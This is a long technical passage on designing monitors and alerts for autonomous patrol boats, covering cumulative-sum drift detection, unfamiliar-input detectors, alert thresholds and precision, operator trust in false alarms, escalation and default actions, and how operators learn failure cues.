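The alert fires when the total passes a threshold h. While the boat is healthy, the allowance, k, keeps pulling the total back towards zero. If the mean has risen by more than k, the total tends to climb. A second total, with the signs reversed, detects a fall in the mean. The best value for k is half the shift the engineers want to catch, so for a shift of half a standard deviation k is 0.25.

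For example, hourly counts of 15, 13, 12, 16 and 14 give z values of 1, 0.33, 0, 1.33 and 0.67. The total after each hour is 0.75, 0.83, 0.58, 1.67 and 2.08. No single hour looks remarkable, but after five hours the total is about a quarter of the way to a threshold of 8.

An approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives the average number of readings before one total fires. With b standing for h + 1.166, the formula is:

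average number of readings = (e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / 2k²

With k = 0.25 and h = 8, b is 9.166 and 2kb is 4.583, so on a healthy boat each total fires about every 738 readings. Two totals run side by side, so there is a false alarm about every 369 readings. After a shift, subtracting its size from k changes k from 0.25 to −0.25, and the formula then gives a delay of 29 readings, or about three watches. The downward total hardly ever fires in that time.

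The three-deviation limit produces a false alarm every 370 readings. The cumulative sum has nearly the same false-alarm rate but detects the worn steering about five times as fast.

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Average readings before a three-deviation limit fires | Average readings before the cumulative sum fires |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 369 |
| 0.25 | 281 | 84 |
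| 0.5 | 155 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | About 3 |

The fixed limit detects large shifts faster, so engineers often run both, although together they give more false alarms than either alone. Even with one method, a false alarm every 370 hours per boat means one every four or five watches across eight boats, from this measure alone, so the threshold needs to be decided separately.

The total also gives a rough date for the shift, which probably began just after the total was last at zero. An alert can include that date, as in "more corrections than usual since Tuesday", so that a maintainer knows where to start looking.

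These figures assume that each reading is independent of the one before, but hourly counts from the same night are not independent. In a lecture example from Bourazas, a one-sided chart that should produce a false alarm every 200 readings produces one every 38 when each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one. The usual remedy is to predict each reading from the ones before it and add up the prediction errors. A change in spread can also set off the chart. In the same lecture, doubling the standard deviation does so after about 15 readings, although the mean has not moved. If readings from rough water are included in a chart set up for calm water, the weather alone may trigger an alert.

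The advantage also shrinks if a fault keeps growing, because the error soon becomes large enough to cross the three-deviation limit. With daily checks of the drifting compass from the earlier example, the same cumulative sum would detect the error after about 14 days on average, and the three-deviation limit would detect it after about 18.

How engineers express a measure can also matter. Krasnovsky ran a related drift test on the shares of processor time that 11 software components used, once with the raw shares and once with the logarithms of their ratios. Both versions detected all 250 changes. The ratio version detected 207 of them earlier, and its average lead was 50 seconds, but it also gave slightly more false signals. With a stricter threshold that made false signals equal between the two versions, the lead was still 39 seconds. Krasnovsky did not measure how long before any real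 harm the alerts came. For the boats, engineers could try several forms of a measure on recorded patrols before choosing one.

### Unfamiliar input

A boat's vision software can misread a scene while every number the boat reports looks normal, and nobody at sea has the correct answers to check it against. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, describes how monitors use indirect signs for this reason. One is data drift, in which the inputs as a whole move away from the training data, as they would if boats trained on summer images worked through a winter. Another is out-of-distribution input, which falls well outside the range of the training data, such as the fish farm that one boat mistook for a group of small craft.

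One common detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar scenes less accurately than familiar ones, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the scene is new. Such a detector might flag the fish farm before the boat goes to investigate. It would probably not flag the error when the vision software misidentifies an ordinary fishing boat in good light.

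There is little evidence of how well these detectors work outside their developers' own test sets. A good score on a test set is weak evidence, because the developer chose the unfamiliar images and may have chosen ones that are easy to tell from familiar ones. At sea, the hard cases are likely to be objects that resemble familiar ones, such as a raft that looks a bit like a dinghy.

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of two monitors on a civilian car, a Volkswagen ID.3 fitted with cameras and laser scanners, in a German car park. In one scene, a person lay in the car's path. The training images had included pedestrians but none lying down, and the detector flagged the scene and triggered an emergency stop. The researchers staged the scenes and assessed the results only qualitatively. They report no miss rate or false-alarm rate, so the trial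 shows that the detector can work but not how often it does.

### Unusual or dangerous

Aslam and colleagues then retrained the vision software with recordings of the first encounter and repeated the scene. This time the detector did not flag the person, and there was no emergency stop. They count this as a success because the software now recognised a pedestrian. But a moving car would have hurt the person just as badly as before, and avoiding them was now left to the ordinary driving software.

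A detector of unfamiliar input measures how far a scene is from the training data. Vision software tends to make more mistakes on unfamiliar scenes, but this distance is still often a poor guide to danger. The detector may flag the boat that safely avoids a drifting container, because its behavior looks unusual, and miss the boat with the mistyped waypoint if everything it measures looks normal.

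Designers therefore have to base alerts directly on dangerous consequences, such as how soon a boat will cross the boundary or how close it will come to the ferry. Unfamiliar input should trigger a quieter notice advising the operator to rely less on the boat's identifications.

The response should also differ. An emergency stop was reasonable in a car park, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on robots, points out that stopping can be hazardous, for example when a robot is balancing or carrying a load. A boat that stops in a shipping lane whenever it meets a strange float would cause more trouble than it prevents. The survey also notes that detecting unfamiliar input is useful only if the rest of the system acts on it. The patrol boat might sensibly keep its distance and send the operator a picture.

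Retraining a detector on whatever it flags creates the same weakness as letting a baseline update itself. An adversary could send odd-looking but harmless craft past the boats until the detector stops flagging them, and then use one for an attack. Someone should review the flagged images before they go into the training set.

### Sensors that fail together

Comparing data from different sensors can expose errors that no single sensor would reveal. In another of the car-park scenes, Aslam and colleagues placed a box with a picture of a vehicle on it in the car's path. The camera software classified the box as a truck, but the software for the laser scanner, which measures shape, found some scattered points and no vehicle. The monitor calculated a zone from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. When the box came within that zone, the monitor flagged the disagreement and the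 car stopped.

The zone is meant to limit false alarms. The two sensors have different ranges and fields of view, so comparing everything they detect would produce constant mismatches over irrelevant objects. For the patrol boats, an equivalent zone would cover the water a boat could reach in the next two or three minutes.

A disagreement between two sensors does not show which is wrong. The full design calls for a majority vote among several independent sources, but the test had only two, too few for a majority. Stopping was the right response because there was a real box in the way. With three sources, the vehicle could ignore the one that disagreed and continue, but that would be a mistake if the other two shared a fault.

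Suppose each of two sensors fails in one hour out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, the sensors fail together in one hour out of a million. If a tenth of each sensor's failures come from a cause they share, they fail together in about one hour out of 10,000, which is 100 times as often. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists software, communication links, calibration and power as things that redundant parts may share. Eight boats with the same model of navigation receiver would all accept the same false signal.

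A monitor that takes its data from the system's own sensors has the same weakness. Suppose an adversary gradually shifts boat five's reported position until it is two kilometres off. The boundary alert does not fire because the reported track is well inside the boundary. The residual between ordered and measured motion stays small because the error grows by only a few centimetres each second. The surveillance monitor would record the boat as having watched water it never visited. Nenchev and Sotiriadis acknowledge that false measurements can hide violations from their monitor. They suggest comparing commands with observed motion, adding overlapping sensors, and protecting the signals that the monitor uses. Engineers can also allow for larger errors when they compute the safe sets, but this produces more alerts.

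In the interview, the operator asked for an alert when a boat's reported position and the shore radar disagree. For example, a rule could fire when the difference exceeds 200 metres on three radar sweeps in a row. A cumulative sum of the same difference could catch a slower deception that stays under 200 metres. Neither rule works in the inlet that the radar does not cover, and both can produce false alarms when the radar confuses two boats that pass close together. The alert should therefore show both positions and leave the operator to judge, perhaps by asking the boat for a camera picture of the nearest landmark.

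### What developers use, and when a person takes over

Developers seem to have relied mainly on the simpler checks, at least until recently. For *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked people who build autonomous systems how they monitor them in operation. Checks of values and ranges were the most common, at 29 per cent, followed by checks against requirements at 21 per cent and checks that commanded actions have their intended results at 16 per cent.

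They also asked what happens when a check finds a violation. The most common answer was notifying a human operator, at 30 per cent, followed by handing control to the operator, at 20 per cent. Automatic responses made up most of the rest.

Only 34 people answered these two questions, between April and June 2019, six years before publication. They could choose more than one answer, yet the figures for violations add up to about 100 per cent, so the 30 per cent for notifying an operator appears to be a share of all the answers given, not of developers. In the wider survey, space projects were the largest group, military projects made up 13 per cent, and only 12 per cent of the autonomous components used machine learning. Of the 36 people who said which qualities they tested their software for, only 11 per cent included security, which is worrying for anyone who expects an enemy to interfere.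 Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey, and the new results may well differ.

If about half of the answers involve a person, the handover to that person has to work. Aslam and colleagues describe such a handover in their civilian vehicle design. The vehicle first tries to solve the problem itself, by dropping a source that disagrees with the others or switching to simpler software that does not use AI. If that fails, it alerts a remote control centre, and responsibility for safety passes to a human operator. The operator can see the camera and laser data, change the driving mode, order an emergency stop, steer the vehicle remotely or send someone to it. Responsibility returns to the vehicle only when the operator confirms that the problem is over.

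This order of steps would spare a patrol-boat operator many alerts, and explicitly returning responsibility would prevent confusion about who is in charge. But the researchers have not yet validated the switch to the simpler software, and the car-park tests did not measure how well an operator copes with a handover. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention offers little protection when it comes too late or when the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. The alert specification includes deadline and authority entries to prevent such failures.

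A car that has stopped in a safe place can stay there until the operator responds, but a stopped boat can drift. If a patrol boat cuts its engine 400 metres from the boundary and the current carries it towards the boundary at one metre a second, it will cross in less than seven minutes. The alert for a stopped boat therefore needs a deadline too, which the console should calculate from the current.

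## Setting alert thresholds and delivering the alert

Every alert described so far has a threshold that someone must choose, such as 180 seconds before a boundary or a cumulative sum of 8. A more sensitive threshold catches more problems but produces more false alarms. The right setting depends heavily on how rare real problems are, which is easy to overlook after testing a monitor on recordings full of faults. As before, the patrol-boat figures are illustrative.

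### How many alerts are real

Suppose the eight boats patrol day and night and a monitor checks each of them once a minute, which makes 11,520 checks a day. If two real deviations occur in that time and each shows up in one check, the base rate is one in 5,760. The monitor detects 95 per cent of real deviations and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the other checks.

On an average day, it gives 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 true alerts. The other 11,518 checks produce 0.01 × 11,518 = 115 false ones. Alert precision, the share of alerts that point to a real problem, is therefore 1.9 / (1.9 + 115), or 1.6 per cent. With b for the base rate, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the general formula is:

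precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The operators on duty get a false alert every 12 or 13 minutes. If they spend 60 seconds diagnosing each one and deciding what to do, false alerts take up nearly two hours a day.

Better detection would hardly improve precision, which would be only 1.7 per cent even if the monitor caught every deviation. For half the alerts to be true, there can be only 1.9 false ones a day, so the false-alarm rate has to fall from one in 100 checks to about one in 6,000.

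Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses some real problems. If readings from healthy boats and from boats in trouble follow two bell curves of equal width, setting this monitor's threshold so that half its alerts are true would catch only about 60 per cent of real deviations. To catch 95 per cent while keeping half the alerts true, engineers would need a better measurement.

Precision also changes with the base rate. If an adversary starts jamming the boats and there are 40 real deviations a day, the same monitor at the same threshold has a precision of 25 per cent. An operator who learned to dismiss its alerts in a quiet month would then be dismissing a real problem one time in four.

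### The price of waiting for confirmation

A common way to reduce false alerts is to alert the operator only when several checks in a row flag a deviation. If false alarms were independent of each other, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million, and the fleet would have a false alert about once every three months. Detection would fall to 0.95³, or 86 per cent, provided the deviation lasted for all three checks.

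But the third check comes 120 seconds after the first, and the operator and the boat then need 110 seconds to respond. The monitor would therefore have to detect the problem 230 seconds ahead, and the forecast is reliable for only 190. If the first reading came at that limit, the alert would sound 70 seconds before the boat reached the boundary, 40 seconds too late.

Successive errors are also correlated. Glare that causes a false camera reading at 14:02 is usually still there at 14:03, and a current missing from the model keeps the boat off its predicted track until the tide turns. If a false reading has an even chance of recurring at the next check, three in a row occur once in 400 checks instead of once in a million. The fleet would then have about 29 false alerts a day, and precision would be about 6 per cent.

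Checking more often shortens the wait but makes the readings more dependent on each other. The boundary alert uses three reports a second apart, so confirmation takes two seconds. But readings that close together share nearly all their errors, so the rule filters out little except isolated glitches, such as a corrupted report.

Confirming an alarm with a source that fails for different reasons is usually better. If the shore radar wrongly confirms only one false alarm in 60, the combined false-alarm rate falls from one in 100 to one in 6,000, without a two-minute wait. But the monitor also misses any real problem that the radar fails to confirm.

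### What a false alarm and a miss cost

Aiming for half the alerts to be true is arbitrary. A better threshold comes from comparing what the two kinds of error cost. Let p be the probability that a reading comes from a real problem, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. An alert costs (1 − p)F on average, and staying silent costs pM. The alert is the cheaper choice when:

p > F / (F + M)

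If a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm, the system should alert the operator whenever the probability of a real problem exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent. Even a reading that is 97 per cent likely to be harmless therefore warrants an alert.

The table applies the rule to the eight boats, using the same two bell curves. A false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit and a miss as a loss of 50.

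| Setting | Real deviations caught | False alerts a day | Precision | Cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alert at all | None | 0 | – | 100 |
| Original threshold | 95% | 115 | 1.6% | 120 |
| Threshold from the cost rule | 79% | 8 | 16% | 30 |
| Half of alerts true | 60% | 1.2 | 50% | 41 |

At its original threshold, the monitor is worse than having no alert. The cost rule gives the lowest-cost setting, but five out of six alerts at that setting are still false. The 2 per cent in the rule applies to the weakest reading that triggers an alert. Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is higher than 2 per cent because it averages over all alerts, including those triggered by much stronger readings.

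A requirement can now limit false alarms, which the draft boundary requirement did not do. For example, the limit might be ten false boundary alerts in 24 hours for eight boats on normal patrol.

The result depends on how much harm a miss does relative to a false alert. Engineers can't measure that ratio, so choosing it is a commander's job. If a miss were weighted at 500 units instead of 50, because the boundary belonged to a hostile state, the rule would set a threshold that produced more than 50 false alerts a day and caught 91 per cent of deviations. The rule also gives every false alert the same weight, but the fiftieth of the day probably does more harm than the first, because by then the operator may have stopped taking alerts seriously.

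### High precision that carries no information

A precision of 16 per cent is far below the 85.9 per cent that *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports for a monitor of software agents. These agents use language models to try to fix bugs in code. The monitor replays an agent's steps and flags a run when, for example, the agent keeps repeating the same few actions. It flagged 95.5 per cent of the runs that failed, on average about a third of the way through.

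But 84.3 per cent of all the runs failed, so flagging every run would have had that same precision. The monitor's precision was only 1.02 times as high. The published figures imply that it flagged about 84 per cent of the runs that went on to succeed. On the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, flagging every run did slightly better than the monitor, at 0.914 against 0.904. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that the failure rate dominates this score.

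At its original threshold, the boat monitor has a precision of only 1.6 per cent, so nearly all its alerts are false. But an alert still raises the probability of a real problem from one in 5,760 to one in 62, a factor of more than 90, which makes it far more informative than an alert from the software monitor.

Other results in the same paper show why precision should be reported with the base rate. With a strict limit on repetition alone, the software monitor gave no false alarms but caught only 11.3 per cent of failures. On airline customer-service tasks, its precision was 76 per cent, only 1.27 times the base rate. On retail tasks, its precision of 31 per cent was slightly below the base rate, so flagging runs at random would have been slightly more precise. A navy buying a monitor should therefore ask the supplier how common faults were in the test.

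### How false alarms and misses change behaviour

False alarms take up time and can change how an operator treats the next alert. Researchers distinguish compliance, which is acting when an alert sounds, from reliance, which is continuing other work while no alert is sounding.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared four groups controlling a simulated drone. One group had no automated aid, one had an aid that was always right, and two had aids that were right 60 per cent of the time. One of these imperfect aids gave false alarms and the other missed problems. False alarms made participants worse at handling the problems the alerts were meant to catch. Misses did more harm to their other tasks, because participants spent more time looking for problems themselves.

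Dixon and Wickens reported a similar pattern in 2006, in two experiments in which participants steered a simulated drone, searched for targets and monitored its systems. Later experiments gave mixed results on how separate the effects are. In some, false alarms reduced reliance as well as compliance, perhaps because people who doubt a system's alerts also doubt that all is well when it gives none.

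In 2007, Wickens and Dixon reviewed 16 studies to find out how reliable an aid must be to help. They scored 35 comparisons of people with and without an imperfect aid by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse. A line fitted through the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 63 to 77), below which an aid was more likely to worsen performance than improve it.

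The 70 per cent figure is uncertain. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, measuring the size of each effect instead of whether it was significant. Its line crossed zero at 65 per cent, close to the original, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 per cent. All the negative effects came from two studies by one research group with very similar tasks, and without them there would have been no crossover.

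The table shows some of the results Rein and colleagues collected. An effect of −1 means people with the aid did one standard deviation worse than people without it.

| Task and type of aid | Aid's reliability | Alert precision | Effects on performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone, mostly false alarms | 64% | 67% | −0.78 and −0.42 |
| Simulated drone, mostly misses | 64% | 94% | −0.43 and −0.68 |
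| Simulated flight, only false alarms | 60% | 56% | −2.23 and −2.37 |
| Simulated flight, only misses | 60% | 100% | −1.01 and +0.37 |
| Visual search with no other task | 75% | 23% | +1.84 and +1.02 |

In the flight experiment, false alarms were much more harmful than misses. But the aid in the visual search helped even though more than three-quarters of its alerts were false, possibly because participants had nothing else to do and could check each one. Across all the studies, Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable link between an aid's precision and its benefit.

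Reliability in these studies means the share of all judgements that are correct, including correct judgements that no alert is needed. By that measure, the original boat monitor is 99 per cent reliable, although 98 per cent of its alerts are false. A broken monitor that never gave an alert would score 99.98 per cent. Rein and colleagues had the same trouble with a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It passed the 65 per cent mark when they counted every case where it correctly gave no alert, and fell short when they counted none of them. The 70 per cent figure is therefore no use for setting a threshold on a system that rarely gives an alert.

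In his doctoral dissertation, *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, Schuler (2024) combined earlier experiments and found that as precision rose, people more often obeyed alerts without checking them. When the automation was worse, they more often checked its advice against other information. In his own experiments, participants looked for threats in images while keeping up a tracking task. They adjusted to the quality of the alerts from trial to trial, and accepted some loss of accuracy in detecting threats so that they could give more attention to tracking.

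That adjustment is partly sensible, because someone with two tasks should spend less time on alerts that are usually wrong. But participants in such experiments quickly learn whether an alert was right, while a patrol-boat operator who dismisses an alert may never find out.

### The cry-wolf dispute

If people stop responding to alerts that are usually false, working air traffic controllers should respond more slowly where false alerts are more common. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this "cry-wolf" effect in radar records from five US air traffic facilities. The records covered 497 alerts warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. For each alert, the researchers determined whether it was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the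 aircraft did come too close.

Overall, 47 per cent of the alerts were false. Facilities with a higher share of false alerts did not have more missed or delayed responses to true alerts, or more cases of aircraft coming too close together. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

This is good evidence that skilled people in a real job can still respond well to alerts when many are false, but it is weaker evidence about patrol boats. Controllers watch the traffic continuously and often know about a conflict before the alert, whereas the boat operator may learn of a problem only from the alert. The false share was also only 47 per cent, compared with 84 per cent under the cost rule and 98 per cent at the original threshold. And with only five facilities to compare, Wickens and colleagues could have missed a modest effect.

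Other air traffic systems have much higher rates of nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts and 91 per cent of low-altitude warnings in US en-route centres were nuisances. They based the estimates partly on how often and when controllers responded, so the method could count genuine alerts as nuisances if controllers ignored them.

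*The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes a more extreme case in West African upper airspace, where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. The two true alerts are too few to show whether controllers still respond to true alerts when nearly all are false.

The laboratory and field results can both be right. Participants in the drone experiments had to divide their attention and depended on the aid to notice a fault. The operator's position is closer to theirs than to a controller's, so a designer should assume that frequent false alarms will weaken the operator's response until a trial with the actual console shows otherwise.

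### Graded alerts

With a single threshold, a reading that is 3 per cent likely to be a real anomaly can trigger the same alarm as one that is 90 per cent likely. A graded alert has two or more levels, so the operator can give more attention to the likelier anomalies.

The patrol-boat console could sound a loud alarm for readings above the threshold at which half the alerts are true, and give a quiet notice for weaker readings down to the cost rule's limit. Each day the operators would get between two and three loud alarms and seven or eight quiet notices, of which about one in 21 notices would be real. The total number of alerts is the same as with a single threshold set by the cost rule, but the operators would have to stop what they are doing only for the loud alarms.

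The weakness of a quiet notice is that it gets less attention. About one real problem every three days would reach the operator only as a notice, so the notice has to be quick to check. A small picture of the boat's track beside its planned route might be enough. The notice should become a loud alarm if the probability rises or the time left gets close to the time the operator needs.

Grading the alerts also lets an operator who is free start looking into a possible problem before it is confirmed. The console can post a notice after the first suspicious check and sound the alarm after the third, two minutes later.

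Experiments have not settled whether extra alert levels help. With more levels, the operator has to judge what each one means, and under pressure may ignore every alert below the top level. Two levels are probably enough unless the operator would act differently at a third.

A simpler measure is to tell operators how often each kind of alert has been right. Schuler found that people given this information adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn it from experience, but the information is easy to provide. A line such as "3 of the last 20 alerts of this kind were real" would also help a new operator who has not yet seen 20 such alerts.

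### Whom to tell and when to interrupt

Even with a well-chosen threshold, an alert is useful only if it reaches the right person in a form they can use. Settled guidance on delivery is limited. According to a report for the FAA covering the year to September 2020, the agency had a few standards for air traffic alerts but no handbook on developing such alerts or training people to use them.

An alert should go to someone who has both the authority and the means to act. If a boat is nearing the boundary, the alert should go to the operator. A slow rise in course corrections can wait for a maintainer the next morning, and sending it to the operator as well would only add to the false alarms. A request to cross the boundary should go straight to the officer in charge of the watch. If every alert goes to everyone, each person may assume that someone else is dealing with it.

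McDermott and colleagues require automation to judge whether the operator can be interrupted, and to keep a model of the operator's work for this purpose. Software can't reliably tell how mentally busy a person is, but it can calculate how long an alert can wait by subtracting the time the operator needs from the time left to act. The boundary alert leaves 138 seconds, and noticing, diagnosing and deciding take 75, so it could wait 63 seconds at most. If the operator has just started work on another boat, which takes about 60 seconds, waiting for them to finish would use nearly all of that margin, so the alert should sound at once.

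A fuel alert may be able to wait for hours. The console can hold it until the operator finishes with the current boat, or add it to the list for the next change of watch. It should never hold an alert until it is too late to respond, however busy the operator appears.

Urgent alerts also need a distinct sound. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* warns that when false conflict alerts sound the same as other alarms, controllers may come to disregard them all. On the patrol-boat console, a vision detector that often raises false alarms could likewise lead operators to disregard the boundary alert if the two sound alike.

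### What the message contains

An operator who hears "Boat 5: boundary alert" still has to find the boat, work out how serious the problem is and calculate the time left. Those tasks account for much of the 40 seconds allowed for diagnosis, and the message can do some of them:

> Boat 5 will cross the boundary in 2 min 58 s. Send a new course within 2 min 18 s. Shore radar confirms the boat's position. Without an order, the boat will turn away by itself.

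The deadline matters more than the crossing time because the operator has to act before it. Naming the radar lets the operator know that a false navigation signal is unlikely, which they would otherwise check next. If the radar could not detect the boat, the message should include that, since McDermott and colleagues want automation to report information that it did not take into account. The console should show the text, the projected track and a safe course that the operator can send or change.

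A suggested course of action saves time, but the operator may accept it without checking the evidence. Showing the evidence next to the suggestion reduces that risk only if the operator has time to read it, so the evidence shown has to be short. The operator can press a button to see the rest.

### Grouping related alerts

One cause can set off many alerts. If an adversary starts broadcasting false navigation signals, the reported positions of all eight boats may differ from the radar's within a few seconds. An operator who spent 60 seconds diagnosing each alert separately would need eight minutes. A single message that all eight positions have differed from the radar's since 14:02 points to the common cause and needs only one diagnosis.

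Grouping can hide an urgent alert among routine ones. For example, seven boats might be holding safe courses while the eighth heads for a ferry. The console should group only alerts of the same kind that began at about the same time, and keep any boat with a short deadline at the top. Sorting by deadline is better than sorting by arrival, because the newest alert may be the most urgent.

Repeated alerts from one boat need a different rule. A boat running at an angle to the boundary may be 179 seconds away, then 182, then 178, and an alert with a single threshold would sound each time the figure fell below 180. The usual solution is to sound the alert at 180 seconds and reset it only after the time has risen above, say, 210. Dismissing an alert should silence it only while the situation stays the same. If the operator dismisses it at 170 seconds because they expect the boat to turn, and the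 boat has not turned by 100 seconds, the console should sound it again.

### If nobody answers

The operator may miss an alert because they are ill, away from the console or absorbed in another boat, so the console escalates it to someone else while that person still has time to act. Suppose the officer in charge of the watch also needs 75 seconds to notice, diagnose and decide. The order must leave the console 40 seconds before the crossing, so the officer must hear the alert at least 115 seconds before the crossing. The operator's alert sounds 178 seconds before the crossing, which leaves the operator 63 seconds to respond before the console has to escalate.

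Escalating after 30 seconds without an acknowledgement would leave a more comfortable margin, since the officer would have 108 seconds and need 75. An acknowledgement should only show that someone has taken on the problem. If the operator acknowledges the alert but does nothing, the console should still escalate before the last safe moment. Both screens must also show who is handling the boat, so that the operator and officer do not send it conflicting orders.

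If neither person responds, the machine needs a default action. McDermott and colleagues list requirements that automation keep itself safe when the operator is absent and when its information is wrong. They also advise keeping automation subordinate to the operator at all times, which is hard to reconcile with their advice that designers consider giving it final authority over some time-critical decisions.

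The boundary alert is a workable compromise, because the boat turns away by itself only after the deadline for a human order has passed. People decided in advance that it should turn, and the operator can take control again afterwards. The console should keep showing the alert after the turn, because someone still needs to find out why the boat was heading for the boundary.

### When stopping is the dangerous choice

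Stopping can be dangerous, although designers often make it the default because a stationary machine seems harmless. A stopped patrol boat can drift over the boundary, as in the earlier example. An aerial drone that cuts its motors falls, and one that hovers while waiting for an answer eventually runs out of power. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, no response is safe in every situation, and a machine may need a "minimum-risk transition" that depends on its task. This means moving to the least dangerous state it can reach from its current one.

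For the patrol boats, that state differs from one alert to the next.

| Problem | Default if nobody answers | Why stopping could be worse |
|---|---|---|
| About to cross the boundary | Turn away and head back towards the patrol area | The current may carry the boat across. |
| Converging with the ferry | Slow down and turn away from the ferry's track | A boat stopped in the ferry's path leaves all the avoiding to the ferry. |
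| Reported position disagrees with radar | Steer by compass on a heading chosen before launch | A boat holding its position by a false signal is really moving. |
| Fuel low | Return to base | The boat may no longer have enough fuel to get home when someone answers. |
| Camera failed | Continue the patrol and mark the coast as unwatched | The boat becomes an obstacle, and the coast is still unwatched. |

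Even these defaults can conflict. The turn away from the boundary may point the boat at the ferry, so the software has to check the new course before starting the turn. If no course is clear, avoiding the ferry should come first, because a collision can kill people and a short incursion usually does not. A commander should also decide this order of priority before the mission.

The cost rule applies to default actions as well as to alerts. An unnecessary turn in open water does little harm, perhaps 1 unit against 50 for missing a real problem, so the boat can turn when the probability of a real problem is 2 per cent. If an unnecessary stop in a shipping lane does 25 units of harm, the boat should stop only if the probability is at least 25/75, or one in three. A probability high enough to alert a person may therefore be far too low for the machine to act alone.

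A weapon waiting for permission to fire should normally hold fire by default. The choice is harder for a ship under missile attack, because its crew may die if it holds fire. Commanders who would allow automatic fire in that situation need to weigh the risk to friendly aircraft before the attack starts, while they still have time to clear the area or limit the types of target.

Adversaries can also exploit a default action once they know it. If every patrol boat turns away when another vessel closes on it and no operator answers, an adversary with a few fishing boats and a jammer can drive the patrol boats out of a stretch of water. Varying the direction of the turn would make this harder, but it would also make the boats less predictable to their own operators. It would be better for the console to count default actions by place and time, so that a cluster of them prompts someone to check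 that stretch of coast.

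## How operators learn the early signs of failure

In the invented interview, the patrol-boat operator described a boat that pauses before it turns and "sort of thinks about it", but no alert on the console is based on that pause. The operator seems to have learned a cue, but it is useful only if pauses correlate with trouble, and the operator may have had little chance to find out whether they do.

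### How a slight difference becomes a cue

Gary Klein, known for studying experts whose hunches were right, and Daniel Kahneman, known for studying the mistakes people make when they trust hunches, spent several years looking for where they disagreed and found little disagreement. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) adopt Herbert Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". A person recognizes a pattern in the situation from memory and recalls the answer along with it.

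Chess masters can recognise an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, which lets them find a good move without working through every alternative. The fire commanders whom Klein studied usually considered only one plan. They recognised the kind of fire, thought of a plan that suited it, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem.

A patrol-boat operator probably starts by learning what is ordinary. After several hundred turns, an extra second before the rudder moves stands out, even if the operator can't say what was different. If the steering then fails, and the same thing happens again some weeks later, the operator starts to connect the pause with the failure. An operator who hasn't yet made that connection can tell that a turn is odd but not what it means, which is still useful. Kahneman and Klein regard the ability to see that a situation fits no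 familiar pattern as a mark of real expertise.

### Whether supervising autonomy teaches valid cues

Kahneman and Klein trust an expert's intuition only if the environment is regular enough to provide valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Firefighting and nursing often meet both conditions, but picking shares does not, because if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

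Some faults in an autonomous boat produce more regular signs than others. Worn steering gear will probably cause much the same wide turn each time. Errors in vision software seem less regular to the operator. The software may give the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same image, but no two images of the sea are exactly alike, and a small change in glare can cause it to misclassify a float as a small craft with no outward sign. An adversary who falsifies navigation signals tries to leave no cue at all. Kahneman and Klein nevertheless class warfare, like poker, as very uncertain but regular enough for skill to improve the odds.

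Operators get poor feedback on their predictions of failure. Someone who takes control whenever a boat pauses never learns whether it would have turned safely by itself. Kahneman and Klein retell a story about an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients, and so gave them the disease he had predicted. The operator's intervention instead prevents the outcome that would have tested the prediction, but it can produce the same unfounded certainty. Other faults are found only when a maintainer opens the boat at base, and the person who was on watch may never hear about them.

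Operators can't rely on how confident they feel. According to Kahneman and Klein, nothing in a hunch itself shows whether it comes from skill, and confidence often comes from how consistent the evidence is, even when the evidence is weak. They also expect expertise to be uneven across tasks. An auditor who is good at checking accounts receivable may be much worse at spotting fraud. Similarly, an operator could be excellent at noticing steering problems, have no skill at noticing vision errors, and feel equally confident about both.

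### The exposure problem

Even a perfectly regular fault teaches nothing to people who never meet it. Suppose, for illustration, that a steering fault occurs once in 500 missions and that each operator supervises 200 missions a year. The chance of going a whole year without seeing it is:

(499/500)^200 = 0.67

In that year, 67 per cent of operators will not see the fault, 27 per cent will see it once, and 6 per cent will see it at least twice, the minimum needed to start noticing a pattern. An operator would have to supervise about 1,500 missions, which takes seven and a half years, to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

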